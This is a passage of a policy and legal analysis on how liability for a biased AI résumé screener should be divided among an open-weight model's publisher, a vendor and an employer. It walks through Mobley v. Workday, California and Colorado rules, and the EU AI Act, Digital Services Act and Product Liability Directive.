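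The comparison works for a manager who types a discriminatory letter in a word processor. It is weaker for the billing clerk, because the model produced the lower score and nobody had instructed it to use her name. People would expect a calculator's maker to answer for wrong sums. A publisher can take reasonable care even though, as Howard rightly says, it cannot rule out every harmful use.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, also think primary responsibility may belong with those who deploy a model for a particular purpose. They propose a "duty to inquire" that grows with the risk of the use and how easily people can find the relevant information. A vendor that ignores a clear warning on a model card would face greater liability, and a vendor with a high-risk product should also follow public bug reports and research. They would not require every user to do a full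 technical audit.

Under this proposal, the staffing firm would be in a weak position because it had read the warning. But a careless vendor might prefer a model with an empty model card, since it couldn't then be blamed for ignoring a warning. For hiring, it would be better to treat a missing warning as another reason to test the model.

### Holding publishers to a duty of care

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the legal scholar Choi (2026) rejects the idea that free release should protect a publisher from liability, comparing it to an old and discredited theory that charities should be immune when they injure people. Even a gift that greatly benefits society can require care from the giver. Choi's earlier essay, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), shifts the focus from AI systems to the people who build them. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, also favours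 basing liability on negligence, meaning a developer's failure to take reasonable care.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, goes further in a model bill on product liability. It argues that frontier developers are best placed to prevent harm because only they have access to the design choices, training data and test results. It also says these developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to downstream firms. The argument about access only partly fits the publisher of an open-weight model, because the staffing firm can test the weights itself.

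A duty of care would probably require the publisher to test for common faults, correct the serious ones and describe the rest. Most warnings today are less useful than such descriptions would be. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. They found safety information for 75.2 percent of them, but it was often a general disclaimer that gave no test method or observed failures. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

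The staffing firm learns almost nothing from a warning such as "this model may be biased", since that is true of nearly every model. If the publisher had instead reported that changing the name on a résumé moved scores by up to 0.6 points, the firm would have known what to look for. Chae and colleagues add that a model card can inform the firms that use a model but cannot divide responsibility between them and the publisher. A publisher therefore shouldn't escape responsibility for an easily fixed fault just by mentioning it.

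Researchers disagree about how far a publisher's responsibility extends. Solaiman writes that about half of language-processing researchers think professionals should be responsible for downstream misuse of a publicly released system. The figure comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, in which Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 327 published researchers in May and June 2022. They asked the slightly different question of whether it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways, and 59 percent agreed, including 74 percent of women and 53 percent of men.

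About 5 percent of those eligible responded, and Americans were heavily overrepresented. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed. Someone who thinks it wrong to release an easily misused system may still not want its publisher held responsible for an employer's carelessness. Only 41 percent of respondents wanted governments to regulate the development and deployment of language systems.

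### Dividing duties by role

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), later expanded to cover open models, recommends dividing responsibilities among several parties. It uses a list of 15 measures that Srikumar and colleagues drew up after a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. Each measure has at least one lead party, and some also have supporting parties.

| Role | Leads or shares the lead on | Supports |
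|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the publisher) | Filtering training data, testing, guidance for users, a responsible-use licence, staged release, durable safeguards, digital fingerprints, labelling AI output, monitoring, incident reporting, retiring models, transparency reports | None |
| Model adapter (anyone who fine-tunes the model) | Safety measures for the particular use | Seven of the provider's measures, including data filtering and testing |
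| Application developer (the vendor) | Safety measures for the particular use, labelling AI output, monitoring, incident reporting, enforcing rules, transparency reports | Testing |
| Hosting service (such as Hugging Face) | Moderating hosted models, incident reporting, enforcing rules, retiring models, transparency reports | Monitoring |

Providers lead or share the lead on 12 of the 15 measures. The staffing firm's paired audit would come under safety measures for the particular use, which include checking the adapted model for bias. The guidance gives the hospital group no measure of its own, because it counts organisations that buy finished products as users. This is a serious gap for hiring, since the employer sets the cut-off and decides whether anyone reads the rejected applications.

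The guidance also reports a suggestion that open models should meet a higher standard of testing than closed ones, because their providers can do less after release. Nobel and colleagues argue that open developers should never carry a heavier burden than closed ones. It may be possible to satisfy both, since makers of closed models can reasonably have a continuing duty to monitor and repair them, which could offset the extra testing of open models. Srikumar and colleagues think openness probably adds little to the risk of bias in applications, so there is no strong case for a heavier total burden.

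Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a model's original developers can't predict every modification, and that the firms that modify it may lack the information to find the risks their changes create. They expect that rules for the original developers will be necessary, and would add duties for later developers only where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. But they are mainly concerned with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a developer can test for a dangerous ability before release. In hiring, whether an applicant's name changes the decision depends much more on the finished product.

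Sharing duties also makes it easier for each party to assume that another has done the work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) recommends that regulators require information to flow along the chain and provide ways to seek redress in both directions. The clerk could then claim against the hospital group, which could recover money from the vendor if the vendor had sold it an untested tool. Recovering money from the publisher would be harder, because most permissive licences disclaim liability.

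### Four harder cases

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. Suppose somebody had copied the model to a new page without the warning, and the staffing firm had downloaded that copy. Whoever reposted the model would be responsible for removing useful information, and the original publisher would be less to blame than if it had never given a warning. The vendor would be almost as much to blame as before, because it should have tested a hiring product with or without a warning.

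When someone re-posts a model, the hosting platform could automatically show the parent model's warnings on the copy's page. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, wants platforms to require full documentation for every model and to remove models whose uploaders don't comply. Srikumar and colleagues warn that reviewing documents before upload could turn a platform into a publisher. Copying warnings automatically would avoid most of that problem, but it works only if the re-poster identifies the parent model.

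The publisher might be a student who fine-tuned a model over a weekend and shared it for free. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Courts traditionally gave donors no special protection for being charitable, but legislatures later added limited exceptions. On this view the student owes reasonable care, but for a student that might only mean describing the training data and stating that nobody has tested the model for hiring. Nobel and colleagues would place liability on organisations instead of individual contributors, and give small organisations more protection than large ones.

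Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at Ai2, would exempt only non-profit institutions that do scientific research, release their work for non-commercial use under share-alike licences, and give access only to verified researchers. The student would not qualify. These conditions seem too strict for a volunteer, though Atkinson's main concerns are copyright and privacy. A vendor also has more reason to test a free model itself if the person who released it had no money for testing.

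If the publisher had advertised the model as suitable for ranking applicants, it would bear more responsibility on three of the five grounds. It would have foreseen the use, it might expect to profit from the attention, and it would have made something close to a promise. It should have tested the model on résumés, and a general warning lower on the same page would be a poor excuse for not doing so. The vendor would still have to check its own prompt and cut-off, which the publisher never saw.

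In the last case, the fault comes from a public dataset of past hiring decisions that the model's publisher used for training. The dataset's maker should answer for hiding a known fault or describing the data misleadingly. If the description was honest, more of the responsibility belongs with the publisher, who chose the data for this purpose. The Partnership on AI's guidance likewise makes model providers responsible for filtering data. It lists data providers such as LAION in the chain but assigns them none of the 15 measures. That seems too lenient, since a dataset's maker can correct a fault before anyone copies it.

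It may also be impossible to show that the dataset caused the rejection. In Steed's experiments on comment filters, either the base model or the fine-tuning data could produce the same bias on its own. A duty to check data before using it applies even when nobody can prove what effect the data had.

### Comparisons with open-source software and parts

Developers of open-source software also give away work that strangers build into products, and they usually disclaim responsibility for the results. The disclaimer seems fair to a company that gets the software for free and can inspect it. A developer can often trace a bug to particular lines of code and correct them. The staffing firm can't find a bias by reading the model's weights, so it depends more on what the publisher tells it. The clerk never accepted a licence, so it is hard to see why a disclaimer should affect what anyone owes her.

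Nobel and colleagues also point out that an open project may have hundreds of contributors in dozens of countries, which makes it practically impossible to trace responsibility to individuals. This was true of BLOOM, but most popular open-weight models each come from a single company, which trains the model and decides when to release it. An article in Lawfare, a website about law and security, calls Meta's releases "open-access" rather than open source. Arguments for protecting volunteer programmers don't automatically apply to such companies.

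A publisher also resembles a company that makes parts. We don't usually blame a bolt maker when an engineer uses too few bolts in a bridge, but we do if the bolts are weaker than their label says or if the maker helped design the bridge. US courts have begun to consider such arguments about AI. The law firm Anderson Kill reports that one court allowed claims against Google to proceed on a component-part theory.

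It is harder to say when a model is a faulty part, because the same model can be sound in one product and faulty in another, as in Raman's example of the property deeds. A bolt maker states the load its bolts can carry, and a model's publisher could similarly state which uses it has tested and how large the gaps were.

### When many people contribute to one harm

Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems responsible for it. Suppose the base model takes 0.3 points off the clerk's score because of her name, and the examples of past hires in the vendor's prompt, none with a name like hers, take off another 0.3. Her score falls from 7.4 to 6.8. If either effect had been absent, she would have scored 7.1 and got an interview. She would also have got one if the employer had set the cut-off at 6.5. Each party's choice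 was therefore necessary for the harm.

If each effect were 0.5 points, either alone would have lowered her score to 6.9. The publisher could say that she would have lost the interview anyway because of the vendor's examples, and the vendor could say the same about the model. Both would be right, so neither would be responsible under a rule that a party is responsible only if she would otherwise have got the interview.

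*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) calls such accumulating effects "cascades" and recommends auditing whole systems as well as models. These audits would help the vendor and the employer find the problem, but would not determine who should pay. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) proposes treating the parties behind a medical AI system as one enterprise. That could work for a vendor and a hospital group that have a contract with each other, but it is less fair to a publisher who has never heard of either and has no say in what they do.

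It is more practical to let the clerk claim from the employer, which made the decision and is the only party she can easily identify. The employer and vendor can agree in their contract how to share the cost. Each party would still have its own duty of care, and a regulator could enforce that duty without proving whose 0.3 points mattered.

### Would liability end open publishing?

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that uncertain liability rules favour closed developers, who keep control of their models and can comply more easily. Nobel and colleagues add that openness itself creates legal exposure, because a plaintiff can search a published model and its documents for faults, while the maker of a closed model can keep its workings secret. A publisher might respond by writing less on its model cards.

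The strength of this objection depends on the kind of liability. Suppose a screener wrongly denies interviews to 300 of 10,000 applicants, and each of the 300 receives $1,000 in compensation, for a total of $300,000. In the earlier example, a closed model's maker would earn about $100 for writing the assessments, and an open model's publisher would earn nothing. If model makers had to pay for all such harm, a closed developer could refuse hiring customers or raise its price. An open model's publisher could do neither, so it might well stop releasing models.

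A duty of reasonable care would cost much less. At the prices given earlier, having a model assess 1,000 pairs of résumés would cost very little. Preparing good test résumés and interpreting the results would cost far more, but a company that can afford to train a large model can afford that too. A publisher that tested its model and reported the results honestly would not have to pay for harm that occurred because a vendor skipped its own test.

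Publishers would still need to know what counts as reasonable care. AI Frontiers argues that legislators, agencies and courts interpret the standard very differently, and that the emerging customs come mostly from closed developers. A short public list of required tests and disclosures would remove much of this uncertainty, especially for small publishers.

Atkinson accepts that equal legal standards could make open development prohibitively expensive, but replies that nobody has shown that its benefits outweigh its risks. That may be too dismissive, since much of the evidence on biased hiring comes from researchers who could download the models. Even if rules for publishers did no damage to open release, they would not be enough, because many publishers are in China. A billing clerk in Ohio would have little chance of getting money from one of them, and could much more easily pursue a claim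 against the hospital group that rejected her.

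## What the law requires in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the billing clerk could try to sue the hospital group under discrimination laws that are decades old and do not mention AI. California and Colorado have added rules on automated decisions. The European Union has a law written for AI, but its duties for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027. All of these laws place much heavier duties on vendors and deployers than on publishers.

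The laws use different names for the same parties. Colorado's law calls the vendor a "developer". The EU's AI Act calls the vendor the "provider" of an AI system and the publisher the "provider" of a model.

### American discrimination law

Three federal laws matter most in hiring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act covers people aged 40 or over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability. The age discrimination law applies to employers with at least 20 employees, and the other two apply to those with at least 15.

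An employer can break these laws through disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating people differently, or through disparate impact, which means using a practice that looks neutral but unintentionally shuts out one group more than another. The clerk's case is probably one of disparate impact, because neither the hospital group nor the staffing firm knew that her name would lower her score.

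Under Title VII, an applicant must first show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The clerk's own rejection would prove little, but the screener's selection rates and a paired audit could help show a disparity. A repaired version of the same model might serve as the alternative.

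### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case about hiring software tests whether these laws apply to vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers he had applied to. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was turned down for all of them. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

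Workday argued that the laws do not cover a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. The federal laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

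Lin gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer would not be liable for intentional discrimination, because it would not know about the design, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable. But a company that makes spreadsheets is not an agent when an employer uses one to filter out older workers, and neither is an email provider whose service delivers the rejections, because their products take no part in choosing whom to hire.

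Lin dismissed three other sets of claims. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. She also rejected the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. She dismissed the claim under California law that Workday helped employers to discriminate, because Mobley had not said which employers did so, but she allowed him to rewrite it. The disparate impact claims went ahead. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Lin decided only that Workday could be liable if Mobley proves them.

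In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people have to join individually. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard.

Judge Lin ruled on 6 March 2026 that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law, according to HR Dive (2026). The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held the opposite, so the same claim would probably fail in Chicago or Atlanta. Lin dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs rewrite them.

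The rewritten claims survived on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Lin relied on the California Supreme Court's decision in *Raines*, under which an agent is liable for its own conduct whether or not the employer is liable. She also found that California law could apply even to applicants who live in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

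Workday then asked to appeal the age ruling before the case ended. Lin refused in July because an early appeal would not bring the lawsuit closer to its end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

The next question is whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability that it says could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of those people, and that each employer turns on and configures the features itself. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

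Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about whether the features discriminate, because people who sue over rejections have been rejected, and their reports would look much the same even if the features made rejection more likely. Comparing selection rates at the two sets of employers would be more useful.

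No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The plaintiffs may have trouble finding out, because a judge held in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to the timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a vendor builds its product on an open-weight model, the plaintiffs' experts can download the same model and run a paired audit, but they would still need the vendor to supply its prompt and settings.

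The reasoning in the 2024 order probably does not apply to the publisher of such a model. A model that scores people takes part in the decision, unlike a spreadsheet, but Lin's test depends on what the employer delegated and to whom. The hospital group delegated the scoring of applicants to the staffing firm and has no dealings with the laboratory that trained the model. The order does not discuss publishers, so another court could decide differently.

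### Federal policy and California's rules

The federal government used to support claims like Mobley's. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination laws, backed him in 2024 and cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact. Bloomberg Government reports that the EEOC later deleted that guidance. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact wherever the law allows. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* calls the legal landscape "fractured".

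The order did not change the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue. But they have lost the help of an agency that could demand a vendor's records and pay for the statistical analysis. This loss matters more when software screens applicants than when an interviewer is rude to them, because few applicants can prove a disparity on their own.

In California, by contrast, Civil Rights Council regulations in effect since October 2025 state that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated decision systems. An employer may not use a system that discriminates on a protected ground and must keep the related data for four years. The definition of "agent" includes anyone who screens applicants on an employer's behalf, even when software does the screening. The staffing firm would therefore struggle to argue that it only sells a tool.

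The regulations do not require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether anyone tested the system, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Whether the hospital group ran a paired audit could therefore help or hurt it in court. An employer that uses its tests as a defence will probably have to disclose them and give up any privilege over them.

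California's privacy agency has separate rules for larger for-profit businesses. From January 2027, a business that uses software to replace or largely replace human judgement in hiring must tell applicants beforehand and explain the decision if they ask. It must also usually let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person or can show that the tool works as intended without unlawful discrimination. Neither set of rules imposes duties on someone who only publishes a general-purpose model.

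### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination (Byte Back, 2026). The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 (Mondaq, *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, 2026), then replaced the law before it took effect. The governor signed the new act on 14 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026).

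The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the general duty of reasonable care. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care, when the output of an automated system materially influences the result. A score that affects who gets an interview is enough. Vendors have to give deployers documents that cover

- the intended uses and the known harmful ones
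- the categories of training data, as far as the vendor knows them
- known limitations and risks
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review.

They must also announce material updates. A vendor that has never tested its product can apparently comply by describing the few limitations it knows of, because the act does not require it to look for others.

Deployers have to tell people beforehand that they use such a system. If the result is unfavourable, deployers have 30 days to explain the system's role and how to ask for more information, including the system's name, version and developer. The person can correct factual errors in the data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not default to the system's output. The act exempts most health-care organisations from these duties except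 in hiring, so the hospital group would have to comply.

The act mostly does not cover publishers of general-purpose models. A component's maker counts as a developer only if they designed, marketed or documented it for use in this kind of decision system. Even then, the act excludes them if another company built the component into such a system without their actual knowledge. It also excludes an earlier developer if an unrelated company has modified their system in a way that changes its intended use.

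The knowledge rule seems too generous to some publishers. A publisher that advertises its model as suitable for ranking applicants but never asks who downloads it could argue that it had no actual knowledge of the staffing firm's product. Open release makes this argument easy because a publisher learns so little from downloads. A publisher that requires people to state their plans before downloading would know more about later uses, and might therefore have more legal obligations.

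Only Colorado's Attorney General can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. It can sue without waiting if the violation can't be fixed or if the company broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly. The state legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City's experience with a complaint-driven agency suggests that this funding may not be enough.

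A rejected applicant can't sue over a missing notice, but can still sue for discrimination under existing state law. In such a suit, the act requires the court to divide fault between developers and deployers. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If a court awarded the clerk $50,000 and found the staffing firm 60 percent at fault and the hospital group 40 percent, the firm's share would be $30,000 and the group's $20,000. The act doesn't change existing law on whether the clerk could collect the full $50,000 from one of them.

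Vendors and employers often agree in advance that one will pay whatever the other owes. The act voids such a clause if it covers a party's own discriminatory conduct. The hospital group couldn't use such a clause to recover its $20,000 from the staffing firm, though either company may buy insurance. A vendor can still protect itself by contract against uses it never intended, provided it supplied the required documents. The rule limits the private cost-sharing between employer and vendor described earlier, but it also gives each of them a reason to test, since neither can transfer its own share of the liability by contract.

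The act does not count content moderation as a consequential decision, so the forum owes nothing under it when its filter hides a comment.

The Attorney General must adopt detailed rules before the act takes effect. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects to several of them on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Under the October draft, a system is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the decision matched it. The employer can rebut this with evidence such as an independent review. Crenshaw argues that the presumption penalises accuracy, because a careful recruiter will often agree with a good tool. But people often follow biased recommendations too, so it seems reasonable to make the employer show that the recruiter judged independently.

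The draft would also give applicants their own score on request. The clerk would learn that she got 6.8, which is useful if she knows that the cut-off was 7, but not that she would have got 7.4 with a different name. Since the act requires disclosure of only the name and developer of the finished system, she might never find out which base model it uses.

### Attempts to override state laws

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them in Congress, through the White House and in court. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but courts can strike them down and Congress can override them.

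Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act in April 2026. In October, Mills (2026) wrote in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit had suspended enforcement. That is doubtful for the new act, because the suit challenged the law it replaced. The October draft rules keep the date of 1 January 2027, as Crenshaw notes. The Attorney General has refused to promise a grace period, but the office says it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Unless a court or the legislature steps in, Colorado employers should expect to need their notices ready by 1 January.

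### Who counts as a provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its exemption for minor tasks does not cover systems that profile people, so a résumé screener will hardly ever qualify. The high-risk list does not include comment filters.

The provider of a high-risk system has the most duties. It must manage risks, check its data for bias, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and register the system in an EU database. For hiring tools, the provider assesses its own compliance, whereas New York City requires an independent auditor. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, keep logs, and tell applicants that the system is in use. A hospital group that provides a public service must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights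 before it starts using the system. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

The staffing firm is a provider from the beginning, because it develops a hiring system and sells it under its own name. Downloading the underlying model from somebody else doesn't change this. Article 25 deals with companies that take over a finished system. They become its provider if they

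- put their own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer can trigger the last of these without writing any code. If the hospital group told a general-purpose chat assistant to rank job applicants, the group would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties above. Many small employers who try this probably don't know that it makes them providers.

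The original provider must then cooperate with the new one and give it information, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools. If a system is already on the market by then, the provider's duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore delay those duties by selling an early version without significantly changing its design afterwards.

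### What publishers of open models owe

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless somebody puts them on the market as high-risk systems. A company therefore can't avoid the Act's rules for hiring software by releasing its applicant-screening tool for free.

Most publishers release models rather than complete systems, and Article 53 covers those that are general-purpose. It normally requires the publisher to

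- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

The EU's AI Act exempts publishers of open models from preparing technical documentation and from providing information to companies that build on the models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Licences that allow only research or non-commercial use do not qualify. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

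The exemption for open models suits hiring poorly. A vendor that builds a screener on an open model has only the model card to rely on, whereas it would be entitled to information about a closed model. Article 25 complicates this by requiring suppliers of parts for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information they will provide. It exempts open-source parts, but not general-purpose models, even if they are open. It is hard to see how the publisher of an open model could sign such an agreement with a vendor it does not know about.

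The training summary is more useful to auditors. In it, the publisher has to name the main datasets and list many of the websites it collected text from. The summary could show, for example, that a model was trained on a dataset whose creators later withdrew it, though it doesn't let anyone search the text.

Many popular models are too small for Article 53. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, images or video. A common estimate is

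training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

By this estimate, a model with a billion parameters would reach the limit only after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Most downloads are of smaller models, so the publishers of many of these models have no obligations, not even to provide the summary.

Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold for that model would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A forum that fine-tuned it on 100,000 comments of 100 tokens each, going through them three times, would train on 30 million tokens and use about 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly 1/220,000 of the threshold. Anyone who exceeded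 the threshold would have to document only their own changes.

Basing documentation duties on the amount of computation used in training makes sense, but that amount is a poor guide to fairness. A few thousand biased examples can change whom a model rejects, and so can a vendor's badly written prompt, without any training. The high-risk rules have to cover these changes, because those rules depend on what a system is for and not on how much it was trained.

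### Duties for comment filters

In the EU, the forum's duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. The forum's terms of service must explain how it moderates, including its use of algorithms, and it must apply its rules carefully and with regard to users' rights. When it hides a comment and has the writer's contact details, it must tell the writer why and whether software made the decision. The notice recommended earlier for every hidden comment is therefore a legal duty for a forum that serves people in the EU.

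The EU's Digital Services Act exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in yearly turnover from several of its duties, so a forum with two paid staff would not have to run an appeals process. Larger platforms must run one and may not rely on software alone to decide appeals. They must also publish estimates of their filters' error rates.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, pay for independent audits and report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. But even these platforms don't have to report accuracy by dialect or by the group a comment mentions, so a filter that wrongly hides comments in African American English could still have a low error rate for English as a whole.

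The EU's Digital Services Act places no duties on someone who only publishes a filter or its training data. In the United States, even a forum that uses the filter is largely free to hide what it likes. Section 230, a federal law, shields websites that remove material in good faith, and the Supreme Court has treated a platform's choices about what to show as protected speech.

### The new Product Liability Directive

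The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on defective products and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A student who shares a weekend project would be exempt. A large company may not be, because supplying software free of charge can still be a commercial activity. Recital 14 gives the example of software supplied in exchange for personal data. The directive does not specify whether a company acts commercially when it gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud service, so courts will have to decide.

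Under recital 15, if a vendor builds open-source software into a commercial product and that software is defective, an injured person can claim from the vendor but not from the volunteer who wrote it. If the software came from a company acting commercially, the person can claim from both the vendor and that company. Neither can exclude this liability by contract, so a disclaimer in an open licence has no effect on an injured person. Recital 31 says that a maker can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", so disclosing a dangerous fault in a model card wouldn't excuse it.

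The directive would help the clerk very little, because it compensates people for death, personal injury, damaged property and lost data. Under Recital 24, neither discrimination nor a purely financial loss, such as missing out on a salary, should by itself trigger liability. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so the clerk might have a claim if the rejection had made her ill. She would still have to show that the screener was not as safe as people are entitled to expect.

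The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims over biased hiring tools therefore rest on older discrimination and data protection law.

### The résumé screener under both systems

The table assumes that the publisher released a general-purpose model under a permissive licence and did not advertise it for hiring.

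| | Publisher | Staffing firm | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Probably nothing | Liable for discrimination if it acts as the employer's agent | Liable for discrimination |
| California | Probably nothing | Liable for its own part in screening | Liable for discrimination; keeps records for four years |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Nothing | Documents, notice of updates and a share of fault | Notices, explanations, human review and a share of fault |
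| AI Act | Copyright policy and training summary, unless the model is too small | Full duties of a high-risk provider, from December 2027 | Oversight, logs and notice to applicants, from December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Nothing for discrimination alone | Nothing for discrimination alone | Nothing for discrimination alone |

If the clerk lives in Colorado and applies in February 2027, the hospital group has to tell her that it uses the screener and explain the screener's part in her rejection. She can ask for a person to review her résumé, which may be her quickest way to get the interview. If that fails, she can sue the hospital group and the staffing firm for discrimination. Her lawyer would need to show that the screener treats names like hers worse in general, which would require access to the screener or its records.

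If she lives in the EU, she can bring a claim against the hospital group under national laws that carry out the EU's equality directives. These laws also prohibit unintentional discrimination, and they shift the burden of proof to the employer once she presents facts that suggest discrimination. Those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, although an employer's refusal to give any information can count against it.

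Data protection law may help the clerk sooner than the AI Act. It restricts decisions that software makes alone, and the hospital group's automatic cut-off looks like one. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company was itself making an automated decision when a bank relied heavily on its score. The same reasoning could apply to the staffing firm, much as Judge Lin's reasoning does in California. From December 2027, the AI Act would also let the clerk demand an explanation and complain to the authorities, but it gives her no right to compensation.

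No court in the United States or the EU appears to have held the publisher of an open-weight model liable for discrimination by a product that someone else built on it. Mobley's lawsuit against Workday will not settle the question, because Workday sells its own screening tools. A better test would be a case against a publisher that had advertised its model for ranking applicants and knew which firms were using it.
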